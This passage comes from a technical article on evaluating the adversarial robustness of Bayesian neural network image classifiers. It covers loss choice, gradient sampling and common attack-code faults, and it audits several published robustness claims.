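The inequality makes the average loss an upper bound on $L(\bar p)$, the loss of the averaged prediction. $L(\bar p)$ is the quantity that matters, and an attack can raise the average loss without raising it. $L(\bar p)$ is also directly tied to the predicted label, which in a two-class model is wrong exactly when $L(\bar p)$ exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The average loss has no such threshold, and in the example it is 1.61 for the original image even though the model classifies that image correctly.

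However, the inequality compares the two losses at the same input, and the two attacks generally end at different inputs, so it does not prove that every perturbation found with the average loss is worse. If an attacker could find the global maximum of $L(\bar p)$, no other perturbation would give the true class a lower mean probability, and in a two-class model that attack would succeed whenever any attack could. But PGD only finds a nearby local maximum, so on some images an attack on the average loss may reach an adversarial input that the better-founded attack on $L(\bar p)$ misses.

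With three or more classes, even the true maximum of $L(\bar p)$ can miss. One perturbation might produce mean probabilities of 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, with the true class still ahead, while another produces 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15. The loss is higher for the first, but only the second changes the label. A margin loss avoids this problem:

$$\max_{k\ne y}\ln\bar p(k\mid x)\;-\;\ln\bar p(y\mid x)$$

The margin loss is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong. Accuracy under each attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so an evaluator can run attacks on several losses and count an image as broken if any attack succeeds.

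The choice of loss matters more when the sampled networks' predictions differ more. If every network classifies an unaltered image with the same confidence, the weights are equal and the two losses have the same gradient. Bortolussi and colleagues analysed an idealised limit of this kind, in which the expected gradient vanishes although the gradients of individual networks do not. The gradients of the two losses differ once the attack moves the image to a point where the networks' predictions differ.

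### Attacking one random sample

A simpler attack uses one posterior sample at a time. If the attacker draws one network and keeps it for the whole attack, the resulting input is adversarial for that network, but it changes the averaged prediction only if enough of the other networks are vulnerable to it too. If the attacker draws sample 3 from the example, every step targets a network that was already wrong before the attack began.

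The attacker can instead draw a new network at every step. The expected gradient is then that of the average loss, not the loss of the averaged prediction, so the attack has the wrong objective. Using only one network per step also maximizes the sampling noise. PGD adds another error by taking the sign of the gradient. Suppose a pixel's gradient is $+1$ in 70% of networks and $-5$ in the other 30%. The mean gradient is $-0.8$, so the pixel should get darker, but a one-sample attack brightens it in 70% of steps.

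The best-known case is *Adv-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018), which combined a variational BNN with adversarial training, where the model learns to classify attacked images correctly. The paper reported a significant improvement over ordinary adversarial training, using a PGD attack that drew one new set of weights at each step. *Comment on Adv-BNN* (Zimmermann, 2019) repeated the test on the released model for STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with gradients averaged over several draws of the weights.

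| Accuracy on STL-10 | Clean | One draw, ε = 0.035 | Averaged gradient, ε = 0.035 | One draw, ε = 0.07 | Averaged gradient, ε = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, retrained on the stronger attack | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

After some tuning, a non-Bayesian network with adversarial training scored 30.6% at the smaller radius and 10.8% at the larger. At the larger radius, the BNN seemed almost twice as accurate as the non-Bayesian network under the one-draw attack, but slightly less accurate under the averaged-gradient attack. Retraining the BNN on the stronger attack put it a little ahead again. Zimmermann suggests this lead may be due to the choice of hyperparameters.

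Both attacks in this comparison target the average loss. Zimmermann's stronger attack averages gradients, which reduces their noise, and this accounts for the fall in accuracy from 21.1% to 8.6%. Longer attacks would not have closed the gap, because Zimmermann ran 150 steps and found that more did not increase the success rate. An attack on the loss of the averaged prediction might have lowered the BNN's accuracy further. Zimmermann does not report how many draws went into each averaged gradient, and tests only one dataset because of problems in the published code for the others. The comment is therefore stronger evidence against the original comparison than about adversarially trained BNNs in general. Feng and colleagues later found both shortcuts, the single random network and the averaged gradient, in published code for other BNNs.

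### How many samples each step needs

When an attacker estimates a mean gradient from $K$ random draws, the estimate contains an error. Let $g$ be the gradient from one draw, $\mu$ its mean over all draws, and $V=\mathbb E\|g-\mu\|^2$ its variance. Ye and colleagues give the standard result for the average $\hat g_K$ of $K$ independent draws, and dividing by the squared length of $\mu$ gives the error relative to the gradient itself:

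$$\mathbb E\|\hat g_K-\mu\|^2=\frac VK\qquad\qquad\text{relative squared error}=\frac{V}{K\,\|\mu\|^2}$$

The number of draws needed therefore depends on how small the mean gradient is compared with the variation around it. If $V$ is 40 times $\|\mu\|^2$, an estimate from 10 draws has a typical error twice as long as the mean gradient. Reducing the error to half the gradient's length takes 160 draws. If the mean gradient then shrinks to half its length while $V$ stays the same, achieving the same relative error takes 640 draws.

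When the gradients of sampled networks cancel, their mean is small. This hinders an attack in two ways, which Ye and colleagues' analysis helps to distinguish. First, it limits what a small perturbation can achieve, because the attacker must submit one image for all the networks. To first order, one perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can raise the expected loss by at most $\epsilon\,\|\mathbb E g\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ sums the absolute values over all pixels. If the attacker could choose a different perturbation for every draw, the limit would be $\epsilon\,\mathbb E\|g\|_1$. For example, if one pixel has a gradient of $+1.0$ in half the networks and $-0.8$ in the other half, a shared perturbation raises the expected loss by $0.1\epsilon$, while separate ones raise it by $0.9\epsilon$ on average. Second, cancellation makes the best shared perturbation harder to find with few draws, but the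 attacker can overcome this by computing for longer. An evaluator has to do so before attributing any robustness to the model.

#### Bias at small sample sizes

The formula $V/K$ applies to the average loss, whose gradient estimate is unbiased at any $K$. The gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction is a ratio, $-\sum\nabla p_s/\sum p_s$, and the expected value of a ratio is not the ratio of the expected values. An estimate from a few draws is therefore biased as well as noisy. With a single draw, the weight $p_s/\sum_r p_r$ is always 1, so the estimate is the same as for the average loss.

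The bias shrinks quickly in the running example. Two thirds of the networks in its posterior give the true class a probability of 0.9, and one third give it 0.01. Averaging over all possible draws yields the share of the expected push that goes into networks that already misclassify the input.

| Draws per step, $K$ | Share of the push into networks already wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 57% |
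| 5 | 11% |
| 10 | 6% |
| Unlimited | 5% |

Extra PGD steps cannot make up for too few draws per step. If the attacker draws new networks at each step, the random errors partly average out, but the bias stays the same. With one draw per step, even a thousand-step attack maximizes the average loss rather than the loss of the averaged prediction.

Neither problem arises if the system stores a fixed set of samples and the attacker has access to all of them. The attacker can then compute the exact gradient of the averaged prediction by using the whole set at each step, and would sample from the set only to save time.

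#### Measurements on stochastic defences

Guesmi and Shafique measured the effect of $K$ on DRIFT, which places four small trained filters in front of a fixed classifier and picks one at random for each prediction. They trained the filters to have gradients that point in different directions, which makes the mean gradient small compared with its variance. The table gives the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier with this defence under PGD.

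| Perturbation radius | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 2/255 | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

At 1/255, accuracy has nearly levelled off by 20 draws. At 8/255, going from 10 draws to 20 still lowers accuracy by more than 6 points, so the 20-draw figure of 18.5% is probably still too high. In the main comparison with other defences, this classifier's accuracy at 4/255 is 56.7%, which is close to the five-draw figure and 18 points above the 20-draw figure.

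If the choice of filter is the only source of randomness, an attacker does not need to sample. Four gradients, one for each filter, give the exact average with less computation than five random draws. The same applies to a deep ensemble that picks one member at random.

DIGN is a more recent and harder case. Ye and colleagues report that gradients from different noise draws are nearly orthogonal, and that without a smoothing filter the model loses accuracy as the attacker uses more draws. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the unfiltered version kept 70% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. When they switched off the noise at test time, accuracy under attack fell to 37%, below the original network's 47%, while clean accuracy hardly changed. Most of the measured gain therefore depends on the noise. The noise may protect the predictions, or it may prevent the attacker from estimating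 the gradient accurately with the draws allowed. Only attacks with many more draws can distinguish these explanations. A BNN evaluation that uses one value of $K$ throughout has the same weakness. The remedy is to double $K$ until accuracy stops falling, at both the smallest and largest radii tested.

### Using the posterior mean weights

Averaging gradients over many networks is slow. *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Däubener, Frank and colleagues, 2020) proposed a faster attack on variational BNNs. The attacker sets each weight to the mean of its Gaussian, which gives one ordinary network, then alters an image to fool that network and submits it to the full BNN.

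They tested the shortcut on MNIST and FashionMNIST, with 50 posterior samples for each prediction. Their networks were often so confident that the probability of the right class was effectively 1 and cross-entropy gave no usable gradient. They therefore used the gap between the highest wrong logit and the right one as the loss. With one-step FGSM, attacking the mean-weight network was about as effective as averaging over five samples on MNIST and seven on FashionMNIST. It took 88 milliseconds per batch on MNIST, compared with 366 for five samples.

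An analysis of gradient signs supports this result. For 1,000 test images, Däubener and colleagues computed a reference gradient from 100 posterior samples and counted how many pixels had the same sign under simpler estimates. The mean-weight network's gradient matched the reference sign on around 70% of pixels, more than estimates from 1, 5 or 10 samples did. Its gradient has no sampling noise, and at small $K$ that noise evidently matters more than the error from replacing a distribution with its mean.

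The approximation works poorly under stronger attacks. On MNIST, PGD with two or more posterior samples per step outperformed it. When Däubener and colleagues ran PGD on the mean-weight network, the perturbations fitted that network too closely and worked less well on the BNN. A longer attack does more damage to the network it targets, but after some point the extra damage no longer transfers to the BNN.

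The shortcut also assumes that the posterior has one peak. HMC samples and the members of a deep ensemble can lie around different peaks, and a network built from the mean of their weights may not classify well. For a dropout network, the equivalent shortcut is to attack the same network with dropout switched off. Both versions are useful for comparing many candidate models during development, or for finding a starting point for PGD on the averaged prediction, but they are too weak to produce the final robustness figure.

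### The procedure

The following attack applies to any classifier that averages probabilities over posterior samples. It takes as input an image $x$, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and its label $y$.

```
choose radius eps, step size alpha, steps T,
       attack draws K, evaluation draws M

delta = random values between -eps and eps
delta = clip(x + delta, 0, 1) - x

repeat T times:
    draw K weight settings w_1 ... w_K
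    for each k:
        z_k = logits of network w_k at x + delta
        l_k = log_softmax(z_k)[y]
    loss  = log(K) - logsumexp(l_1, ..., l_K)
    g     = gradient of loss with respect to delta
    delta = clip(delta + alpha * sign(g), -eps, eps)
    delta = clip(x + delta, 0, 1) - x

draw M new weight settings
p_bar = mean of their softmax probabilities at x + delta
the attack succeeds if argmax(p_bar) is not y
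```

The loss line computes the loss of the averaged prediction from log probabilities. `logsumexp` exponentiates its inputs, adds them and takes the logarithm of the sum, while avoiding rounding very small probabilities to zero. Automatic differentiation then produces the weights $p_s/\sum_r p_r$ without further code. The average loss would instead be minus the mean of the `l_k`, and the two are easy to confuse when reading someone else's code.

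If the $K$ networks do not fit in memory together, the attacker can make two passes. The first pass computes each $p_k$ without gradients, which determines the weight for each network's gradient. The second pass takes the networks one at a time, multiplies each gradient of $-\ln p_k$ by its weight and adds up the results. With dropout, both passes must use the same random masks.

Feng and colleagues used 40 steps, with $K=10$ and $M=100$. Guesmi and Shafique also used 40 steps, with a step size of a tenth of the radius. If the system stores its posterior samples, the evaluation should use those instead of drawing new ones, and the attack can use all of them if time allows.

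Many evaluators run the attack from several starting points and keep the best result. If the classifier draws fresh random samples for each prediction, they should choose among the candidates using one set of draws and measure success with another. If they instead keep whichever candidate fools the evaluation draws, some of the successes will be luck, and the measured success rate will be that of an attacker who gets several tries.

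### The label-prediction benchmark

Feng and colleagues applied this kind of attack to BNNs from four inference methods on three datasets, with a deterministic network of each architecture for comparison. Each entry gives accuracy before and after PGD at the standard radius for the dataset.

| Method | Architecture | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | CNN | 99.26% → 0.57% | 92.33% → 6.73% | not tested |
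| MCD | CNN | 99.39% → 0.52% | 93.04% → 5.37% | not tested |
| PSVI | CNN | 99.21% → 0.64% | 92.58% → 5.50% | not tested |
| FSVI | CNN | 99.27% → 0.60% | 92.58% → 5.45% | not tested |
| Deterministic | CNN | 99.34% → 1.10% | 92.27% → 8.02% | not tested |
| MCD | ResNet-18 | 99.39% → 5.20% | 94.27% → 4.40% | 94.12% → 4.23% |
| PSVI | ResNet-18 | 99.59% → 0.36% | 94.22% → 4.32% | 94.75% → 5.25% |
| FSVI | ResNet-18 | 99.58% → 0.39% | 93.62% → 4.60% | 93.48% → 5.18% |
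| Deterministic | ResNet-18 | 99.56% → 0.39% | 93.93% → 4.64% | 93.46% → 4.74% |

The attack reduces every model's accuracy to below 10%, the accuracy of random guessing among ten classes. Feng and colleagues did not tune the attack to remove the last few per cent, but believe this could be done. Among the small convolutional networks (CNNs), all the BNNs are slightly less accurate under attack than the deterministic network. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, two BNNs are slightly more accurate than the deterministic version and one is slightly less accurate. Gaps this small rule out a substantial Bayesian advantage at these radii.

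If anything, the comparison favors the BNNs. PGD uses the exact gradient of a deterministic network, but for the BNNs it had to estimate the gradient from a few sampled networks, and sampling error could only have weakened the attack. The perturbations still transferred from these small sets of networks to the large ones.

The one-step attack, FGSM, gives very different results on CIFAR-10. FSVI kept 43.9% accuracy, PSVI 37.2% and MCD 26.5%, compared with 24.0% for the deterministic network. After 40 steps of PGD, FSVI and the deterministic network differed by less than half a percentage point, so an evaluator who ran only FGSM could have wrongly reported that FSVI nearly doubled robust accuracy.

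Some of the benchmark's figures need checking before anyone reuses them. On MNIST, the reported FGSM accuracy for MCD with ResNet-18 is 10.19%, the same as the CNN's, with the same spread between runs. The PGD figure of 5.20% is ten times the CNN's 0.52%. These are most likely copying errors.

The description of HMC is also inconsistent. An appendix to the preprint describes a run on MNIST alone, with 10,000 training images, 100 posterior samples and an accuracy of about 96%, but the results include FashionMNIST and give HMC an accuracy of 99.26% on MNIST. The appendix may describe another HMC network, which Feng and colleagues attacked when they re-examined earlier work and which had an accuracy close to 96%. If so, the training set and chain length of the 99.26% network are unpublished, and a reader cannot judge how closely its samples follow the exact posterior. This matters because the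 claim of inherent robustness is strongest for exact inference.

The benchmark also does not measure how much the choice of loss contributes. Feng and colleagues always attacked the loss of the averaged prediction, and when they corrected other people's code, they fixed several faults at once. A direct test would attack the same networks with both losses, using the same number of draws.

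## Implementation faults and the published results they explain

An attack can use the right loss and still fail because of how the code computes it. Feng and colleagues read the published code behind the main claims of BNN robustness and repeatedly found the same few faults. An attack with these faults still runs to the end, but the image it returns may be no harder to classify than the original, and the evaluator counts that image as evidence of robustness.

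### Applying softmax twice

Classifiers usually return logits and leave the softmax to the loss function, a convention that attack libraries rely on. A BNN that averages probabilities has to apply softmax to each sampled network's output before averaging, so it returns probabilities instead. Passing these to a library's standard loss applies softmax a second time. Feng and colleagues report this double softmax in all the earlier work they examined. In one case the second softmax came from CleverHans, a library of standard attacks, and in another from PyTorch's built-in cross-entropy function.

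The second softmax replaces the averaged prediction $\bar p$ with

$$q_k=\frac{e^{\bar p_k}}{\sum_j e^{\bar p_j}}$$

Since every $\bar p_k$ lies between 0 and 1, the largest $q_k$ is at most $e\approx2.72$ times the smallest. If a model is certain of one class out of ten, that class gets $e/(e+9)=0.232$ and each of the others gets 0.085.

| Ten-class prediction | True class, $\bar p_y$ | After second softmax, $q_y$ | Correct loss | Computed loss |
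|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain and right | 1 | 0.232 | 0 | 1.46 |
| All classes equal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Certain and wrong | 0 | 0.085 | infinite | 2.46 |

The loss on an unaltered image that the model classifies confidently should be close to 0. If it is close to 1.46 with ten classes, or 0.31 with two, the code applies softmax twice.

#### Direction and size of the gradient

Feng and colleagues say that the double softmax weakens an attack by making the class probabilities more uniform. For FGSM and PGD, which use only the sign of the gradient, the effect depends on whether the gradient changes direction or only length. The correct gradient and the faulty one are

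$$\nabla_x L=-\frac{1}{\bar p_y}\,\nabla_x\bar p_y\qquad\qquad\nabla_x L_2=-(1-q_y)\,\nabla_x\bar p_y+\sum_{k\neq y}q_k\,\nabla_x\bar p_k$$

With two classes, the probabilities sum to one, so the faulty gradient simplifies to $-2(1-q_y)\nabla_x\bar p_y$, which points in exactly the same direction as the correct gradient. The directions also match with more classes whenever all the wrong classes have equal $\bar p_k$. They match almost exactly when the model is nearly certain of the right answer, because the wrong classes then all have probabilities close to zero. With ten classes, the faulty gradient is then about 85% as long as the correct one. A sign-based step doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so the first step on a confidently classified image is nearly the same with or without the fault.

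The direction can change when the wrong classes have unequal probabilities. Suppose a model gives a photograph of a cat 0.50 for cat, 0.40 for dog and 0.10 for fox. Suppose also that brightening one pixel lowers cat at a rate of 0.01, lowers dog at 0.20 and raises fox at 0.21. The correct attack brightens the pixel, because that lowers the probability of the true class. After a second softmax, the slope of the loss is

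$$0.612\times0.01-0.351\times0.20+0.260\times0.21=-0.009$$

so the attack darkens the pixel instead. This is not necessarily a worse step. Darkening raises dog much faster than cat and so brings the label closer to changing, as a margin loss would. The double softmax tilts the attack towards wrong classes that already have a high probability, which can help or hinder it.

The fault changes the gradient's length far more once the true class has become unlikely. At $\bar p_y=0.001$, the correct gradient contains a factor of 1,000 that the faulty one lacks. This doesn't change a sign-based step as long as the computer can still represent the gradient, but it does affect an attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient or one that stops when the loss hardly changes.

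#### A fault that can hide another fault

The double softmax can partly compensate for using the average loss, because it makes each network's gradient roughly proportional to $\nabla p_s$, and the sum of these gradients is then roughly proportional to the gradient of the mean probability. In the earlier example with true-class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the network that was already wrong contributes 83% of the gradient under the average loss. If the code applies softmax twice to each network's output before averaging the losses, that share falls to 11%, compared with 5% under the correct loss.

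An evaluator who removes the second softmax but keeps the average loss could therefore make the attack weaker. It is safer to correct both together. The repair takes one line:

```
p_bar = mean over samples of softmax(logits)

faulty:   loss = cross_entropy(p_bar, y)    # applies softmax again
correct:  loss = -log(p_bar[y])
```

If a library accepts only logits, the evaluator can pass it $\ln\bar p$, whose softmax is $\bar p$ because the probabilities sum to 1. Feng and colleagues' repaired code adds a tiny constant to each probability before taking the logarithm, which avoids the logarithm of zero. The constant does not restore a gradient that has already become zero.

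### Saturated logits

A network is saturated when the gaps between its logits are so large that the computed softmax is exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the rest. For two classes, let the margin $m$ be the true class's logit minus the other logit. The loss and its gradient are then

$$L=\ln(1+e^{-m})\qquad\nabla_x L=-p_{\text{wrong}}\,\nabla_x m\qquad p_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

In exact arithmetic, a small $p_{\text{wrong}}$ only shortens the gradient. But deep learning usually runs in 32-bit arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is about $10^{-45}$. At a margin of 150, $p_{\text{wrong}}$ is about $7\times10^{-66}$, which the computer stores as zero. The gradient and its sign are then zero too, so no pixel changes. FGSM returns the original image, and PGD returns whatever point it started from.

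Part of the gradient disappears much sooner. The loss's slope with respect to the true class's logit is $p_{\text{true}}-1$, which rounds to zero at margins above about 17. Its slope with respect to the wrong class's logit is $p_{\text{wrong}}$, which stays representable until the margin reaches roughly 90 to 100. Between these margins, the attack computes each step to raise the wrong class's logit, without accounting for the step's effect on the true class's logit.

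| Margin | $p_{\text{wrong}}$ | What remains of the gradient in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.18 | all of it |
| 20 | $2\times10^{-9}$ | only the part that raises the wrong class's logit |
| 150 | $7\times10^{-66}$ | nothing |

In a BNN, some sampled networks may be saturated and others not. If 90 out of 100 are saturated, the attack follows the gradients of the other ten. It may fool all ten without changing the label, since together they contribute only a tenth of the averaged prediction. Using `logsumexp` to compute the loss does not help, because it protects against very small probabilities for the true class, and here that probability is too close to 1.

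Saturation is easy to confuse with the cancellation of gradients between sampled networks, because both make the averaged gradient very small. An evaluator can distinguish them by computing each network's gradient separately. The gradients are cancelling if they are large and point in different directions, whereas the networks are saturated if the gradients are zero. Feng and colleagues advise monitoring gradient values throughout an attack, and say that the gradients should never vanish when the attack targets accuracy. The simplest measure to record is the share of images whose gradient is exactly zero at the first step.

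#### Dividing the logits

Feng and colleagues fixed this fault by dividing the logits by 100 during the attack. A margin of 150 becomes 1.5, $p_{\text{wrong}}$ becomes 0.18, and the gradient no longer vanishes. For a single network, dividing all logits by the same positive number never changes the predicted label.

But it can change the label a BNN predicts, because it changes how much each network contributes to the average. For example, three sampled networks might have margins of 150, −40 and −40 on an attacked image.

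| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Mean for true class | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | wrong |
| Logits divided by 100 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.54 | right |

With the original logits, two confident networks outweigh one. After the division, the network with the largest margin dominates, almost as if the system averaged logits. An evaluator who scored this image on the scaled model would record a failed attack, although the original model gets the image wrong. The reverse error is also possible. Evaluators should therefore use the scaled model only to find perturbations, and should score them on the original model, as Feng and colleagues did. They should also apply any uncertainty threshold to the original model, because dividing the logits makes nearly every prediction look uncertain.

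Another remedy is to compute a margin loss from the logarithms of the probabilities. For a single network with two classes, this loss is $-m$, so a large margin does not shrink its gradient. Däubener and colleagues had used the gap between logits for the same reason. The code must compute the log probabilities directly from the logits, because a wrong class's probability can round to zero, and taking the logarithm afterwards cannot recover the lost value.

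### Layers in the wrong mode

Some layers, such as batch normalisation, behave differently in training and at test time. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each unit's output and divides the result by a standard deviation. In training mode, it calculates these from the current batch of images, while in evaluation mode it uses fixed values saved from training. If an evaluator leaves the layer in training mode, the prediction for one image depends on the other images in its batch.

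Normalising with the batch's own statistics can hide a successful attack. Suppose a unit has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 on normal images, and one image gives it a value of 6. The normalised value is 1. If an attack raises the unit by 3 for every image in the batch, this image's value becomes 9, but the batch mean rises to 7, so the layers after it still receive a normalised value of 1. In evaluation mode, the mean would stay at 4 and the normalised value would be 2.5.

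Batch statistics can also reveal whether an image is clean, noisy or attacked. In Smith and Gal's detection experiments, the normalisation layers stayed in training mode while the three kinds of image went through the network in separate batches. Feng and colleagues point out that the detector could have used differences between the batches to tell them apart.

Monte Carlo dropout needs the opposite setting from batch normalisation, but many libraries control both with a single switch. Training mode turns dropout on but leaves normalisation dependent on the batch, while evaluation mode fixes the normalisation but turns dropout off. If dropout is off during prediction, the evaluator is testing one deterministic network. If it is off only during the attack, the attack targets that one network, and the perturbation has to transfer to the BNN.

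The remedy is to put the whole model in evaluation mode and then switch only the dropout layers back on. Two quick tests confirm the setting. Repeated predictions for the same image should differ slightly, which shows that dropout is active. With the dropout masks fixed, an image should get the same prediction alone as in a batch, apart from tiny rounding differences.

### Step sizes and step counts

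If the PGD step size $\alpha$ is at least $2\epsilon$, each step moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient to one end of its permitted range, so the attack tries only displacements of $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Increasing the step size beyond $2\epsilon$ makes no difference. For example, when $\epsilon = 0.16$, step sizes of 0.32 and 10,000 produce the same attack.

Suppose the loss for one pixel is highest at a displacement of 0.05 and the radius is 0.16. From zero, an oversized step moves the pixel to 0.16, where the gradient points back. The next step moves it to −0.16, and it alternates between these two values until the attack ends. With $\alpha=0.016$, a tenth of the radius, the pixel reaches 0.048 in three steps and then stays within one step of the best value. An attack with oversized steps can still partly work, because for many pixels the loss keeps rising all the way to one end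 of the range.

Steps can also be too small or too few. An attack that starts from the original image cannot move any pixel further than the number of steps times $\alpha$. With 15 steps of 0.01, a pixel can move at most 0.15, so an attack meant to test a radius of 0.3 reaches only half of it. From a random starting point, a pixel may have to move $2\epsilon$ to cross the whole range. Forty steps of $\epsilon/10$ cover $4\epsilon$, which leaves enough steps to change direction.

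A plot of the loss after each step reveals both problems. If the loss jumps up and down throughout, the steps are too large, and if it is still climbing at the end, the attack needs more steps. Keeping the best perturbation found at any step also helps, since the last one may be worse.

### The audit of the vanishing-gradient experiments

Carbone and colleagues tested BNNs on 500 images per dataset with a perturbation radius of 0.1. Their PGD attack took 15 steps from one starting point and used 250 posterior samples to compute each gradient, so the problem was probably not a lack of samples. They also tried random noise, which moved each pixel up or down by the full radius. Bortolussi and colleagues published the same results in the first version of their paper.

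| Reported accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Random noise | FGSM | PGD, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, VI | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| FashionMNIST, VI | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

These figures contain several warning signs. Carbone and colleagues report a clean accuracy of about 95% for the HMC network on MNIST, so its accuracy under PGD was, if anything, higher than without an attack. Leaving every image unchanged would have given much the same result. For VI on FashionMNIST, accuracy under PGD was 91.6%, which is 8 points higher than under the one-step attack and almost the same as the clean accuracy of 92%.

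Random noise did more damage than PGD in three of the four tests. Carbone and colleagues took this to confirm that vanishing gradients make gradient attacks ineffective. But noise within the radius is also an attack, so their table shows that the HMC network's true robust accuracy on the MNIST sample was at most 85.0%, not 97.0%.

Feng and colleagues found three faults in the code. It averaged the gradients of the sampled networks' separate losses, which targets the average loss, a weaker objective than the loss of the averaged prediction. It applied softmax twice. The networks' logits were also so large that many gradients underflowed to zero. Feng and colleagues removed the second softmax, divided the logits by 100 and ran PGD on the loss of the averaged prediction.

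| Re-evaluated accuracy on MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.89% | 11.62% | 2.19% |
| VI | 97.35% | 51.45% | 0.07% |

The VI network still classified about half the images correctly under FGSM, but almost none under PGD.

#### How fair the comparison is

Feng and colleagues list the original figures beside their own, but the two tests differ in more than the repairs. The re-evaluation also used three times the radius and 40 steps instead of 15. A network can withstand perturbations of 0.1 and fail at 0.3, so the drop from 97.0% to 2.19% does not measure the effect of the faults. The re-evaluation shows that these models are not robust at the standard MNIST radius, but Feng and colleagues do not report the models' accuracy at 0.1 under a correct attack.

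Besides the random-noise results, other evidence suggests that the original figures were too high even at 0.1. In a later version of their paper, Bortolussi and colleagues replaced the table with new experiments, in which an HMC network had 86.4% accuracy under PGD at 0.1 and a VI network had 50.8%. The networks are different, so the new numbers do not directly correct the old ones. Feng and colleagues also found no marked advantage for their BNNs at small radii. They report that Blaas (2021) had already compared an HMC network with a deterministic one on MNIST and FashionMNIST and found no difference in robustness.

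#### Which fault mattered most

Feng and colleagues fixed all the faults at once, so their results do not show how much each one contributed. Saturation is the most likely main cause. When it makes the gradient underflow to zero, the attack leaves the image unchanged, which would explain accuracy under attack that equals or exceeds clean accuracy. The double softmax hardly changes the gradient's direction when a ten-class model is confident, and an attack on the average loss still changes the image.

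A comparison in the original paper's supplement also suggests this. Carbone and colleagues attacked three kinds of network on 1,000 MNIST images, but they do not state the attack radius.

| | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic network | 97.7% | 21.2% | 1.5% |
| Ensemble of 100 networks | 99.4% | 20.6% | 0.3% |
| BNN trained with VI | 96.1% | 90.0% | 89.8% |

They concluded that averaging alone does not make a model robust and that Bayesian inference adds something more. If they used the same attack code throughout, the ensemble result also shows that the code could break a model that averages 100 networks. In that case, the problem was specific to the BNN, and very large logits could explain it.

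This comparison also shows that testing an attack on a deterministic baseline is not enough to confirm that it works on a BNN. Underflow depends on the size of each model's logits, so the same code can succeed against one model and have no effect on another. Here the attack seemed to work because the baseline's accuracy fell almost to zero, as it should have. An evaluator needs to check the gradients of the BNN itself.

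The audit also gives some evidence against the proposed explanation for robustness, which is that the sampled networks' gradients cancel. If cancellation had made the gradients vanish, dividing the logits by 100 should not have been enough to find perturbations that make the averaged prediction wrong. This evidence is not conclusive, because the division also changes each network's share of the average. Feng and colleagues say they dispute only the experiments, not the theorem, which concerns an idealised limit.

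### The audit of spectral regularisation

Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization*, start from the view that BNNs are more robust than ordinary networks but still not robust enough in practice. They add a training penalty that limits the expected spectral norm of the weight matrices. The spectral norm is the most a matrix can stretch its input, so a smaller value limits how much a layer can amplify a perturbation.

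Feng and colleagues found that the published evaluation code computed each gradient from one randomly sampled network instead of the averaged prediction. The code also applied softmax twice. They give the PGD step size as 10,000, but the line of code they reproduce has 100,000. Both values are far above $2\epsilon$, so they give the same attack.

Reused code may explain why the attack by Zhang and colleagues drew only one new set of weights at each step. They acknowledge that their software builds partly on the published code for Adv-BNN, whose PGD attack did the same. Evaluators who reuse code should therefore check the attack as carefully as the model.

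To measure the effect of the faults, Feng and colleagues trained a fully connected BNN on MNIST with the published code and attacked it twice. The first attack used the original settings. The second averaged the probabilities of 20 posterior samples, removed the extra softmax and reduced the PGD step to a tenth of the radius. Both PGD attacks took 15 steps.

| Radius | Attack | Original settings | Corrected |
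|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | FGSM | 44.23% | 24.04% |
| 0.16 | PGD | 11.38% | 4.22% |
| 0.3 | FGSM | 25.30% | 8.63% |
| 0.3 | PGD | 3.64% | 0.04% |

This comparison is fairer than the one for Carbone and colleagues' models because the network, radius and number of steps stay the same, and the faults have a smaller effect here. At a radius of 0.16, the faulty PGD attack already reduced accuracy to 11.38%, little better than guessing among ten digits. Using one random network per step was evidently enough to get most images misclassified, and the oversized steps still reached many of the right corners of the allowed region. The faults matter most under FGSM, where the corrected attack lowers accuracy by another 20 percentage points.

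The audit shows that a network trained with the penalty is not robust at either radius. It is weaker evidence on whether the penalty helps at all, because the published table does not include the same network trained without the penalty and attacked with the corrected code. At 0.16, a regularised network with 4.22% accuracy could still be slightly better than an unregularised one, though a benefit that small would have little practical value.

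### The audit of certified training

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021) proposed a form of adversarial training for BNNs in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*. They change the likelihood so that weights score well only if the network withstands the worst perturbation within a given radius. Finding that worst case exactly takes too much computation, so they use mathematical relaxations that give a guaranteed bound on it.

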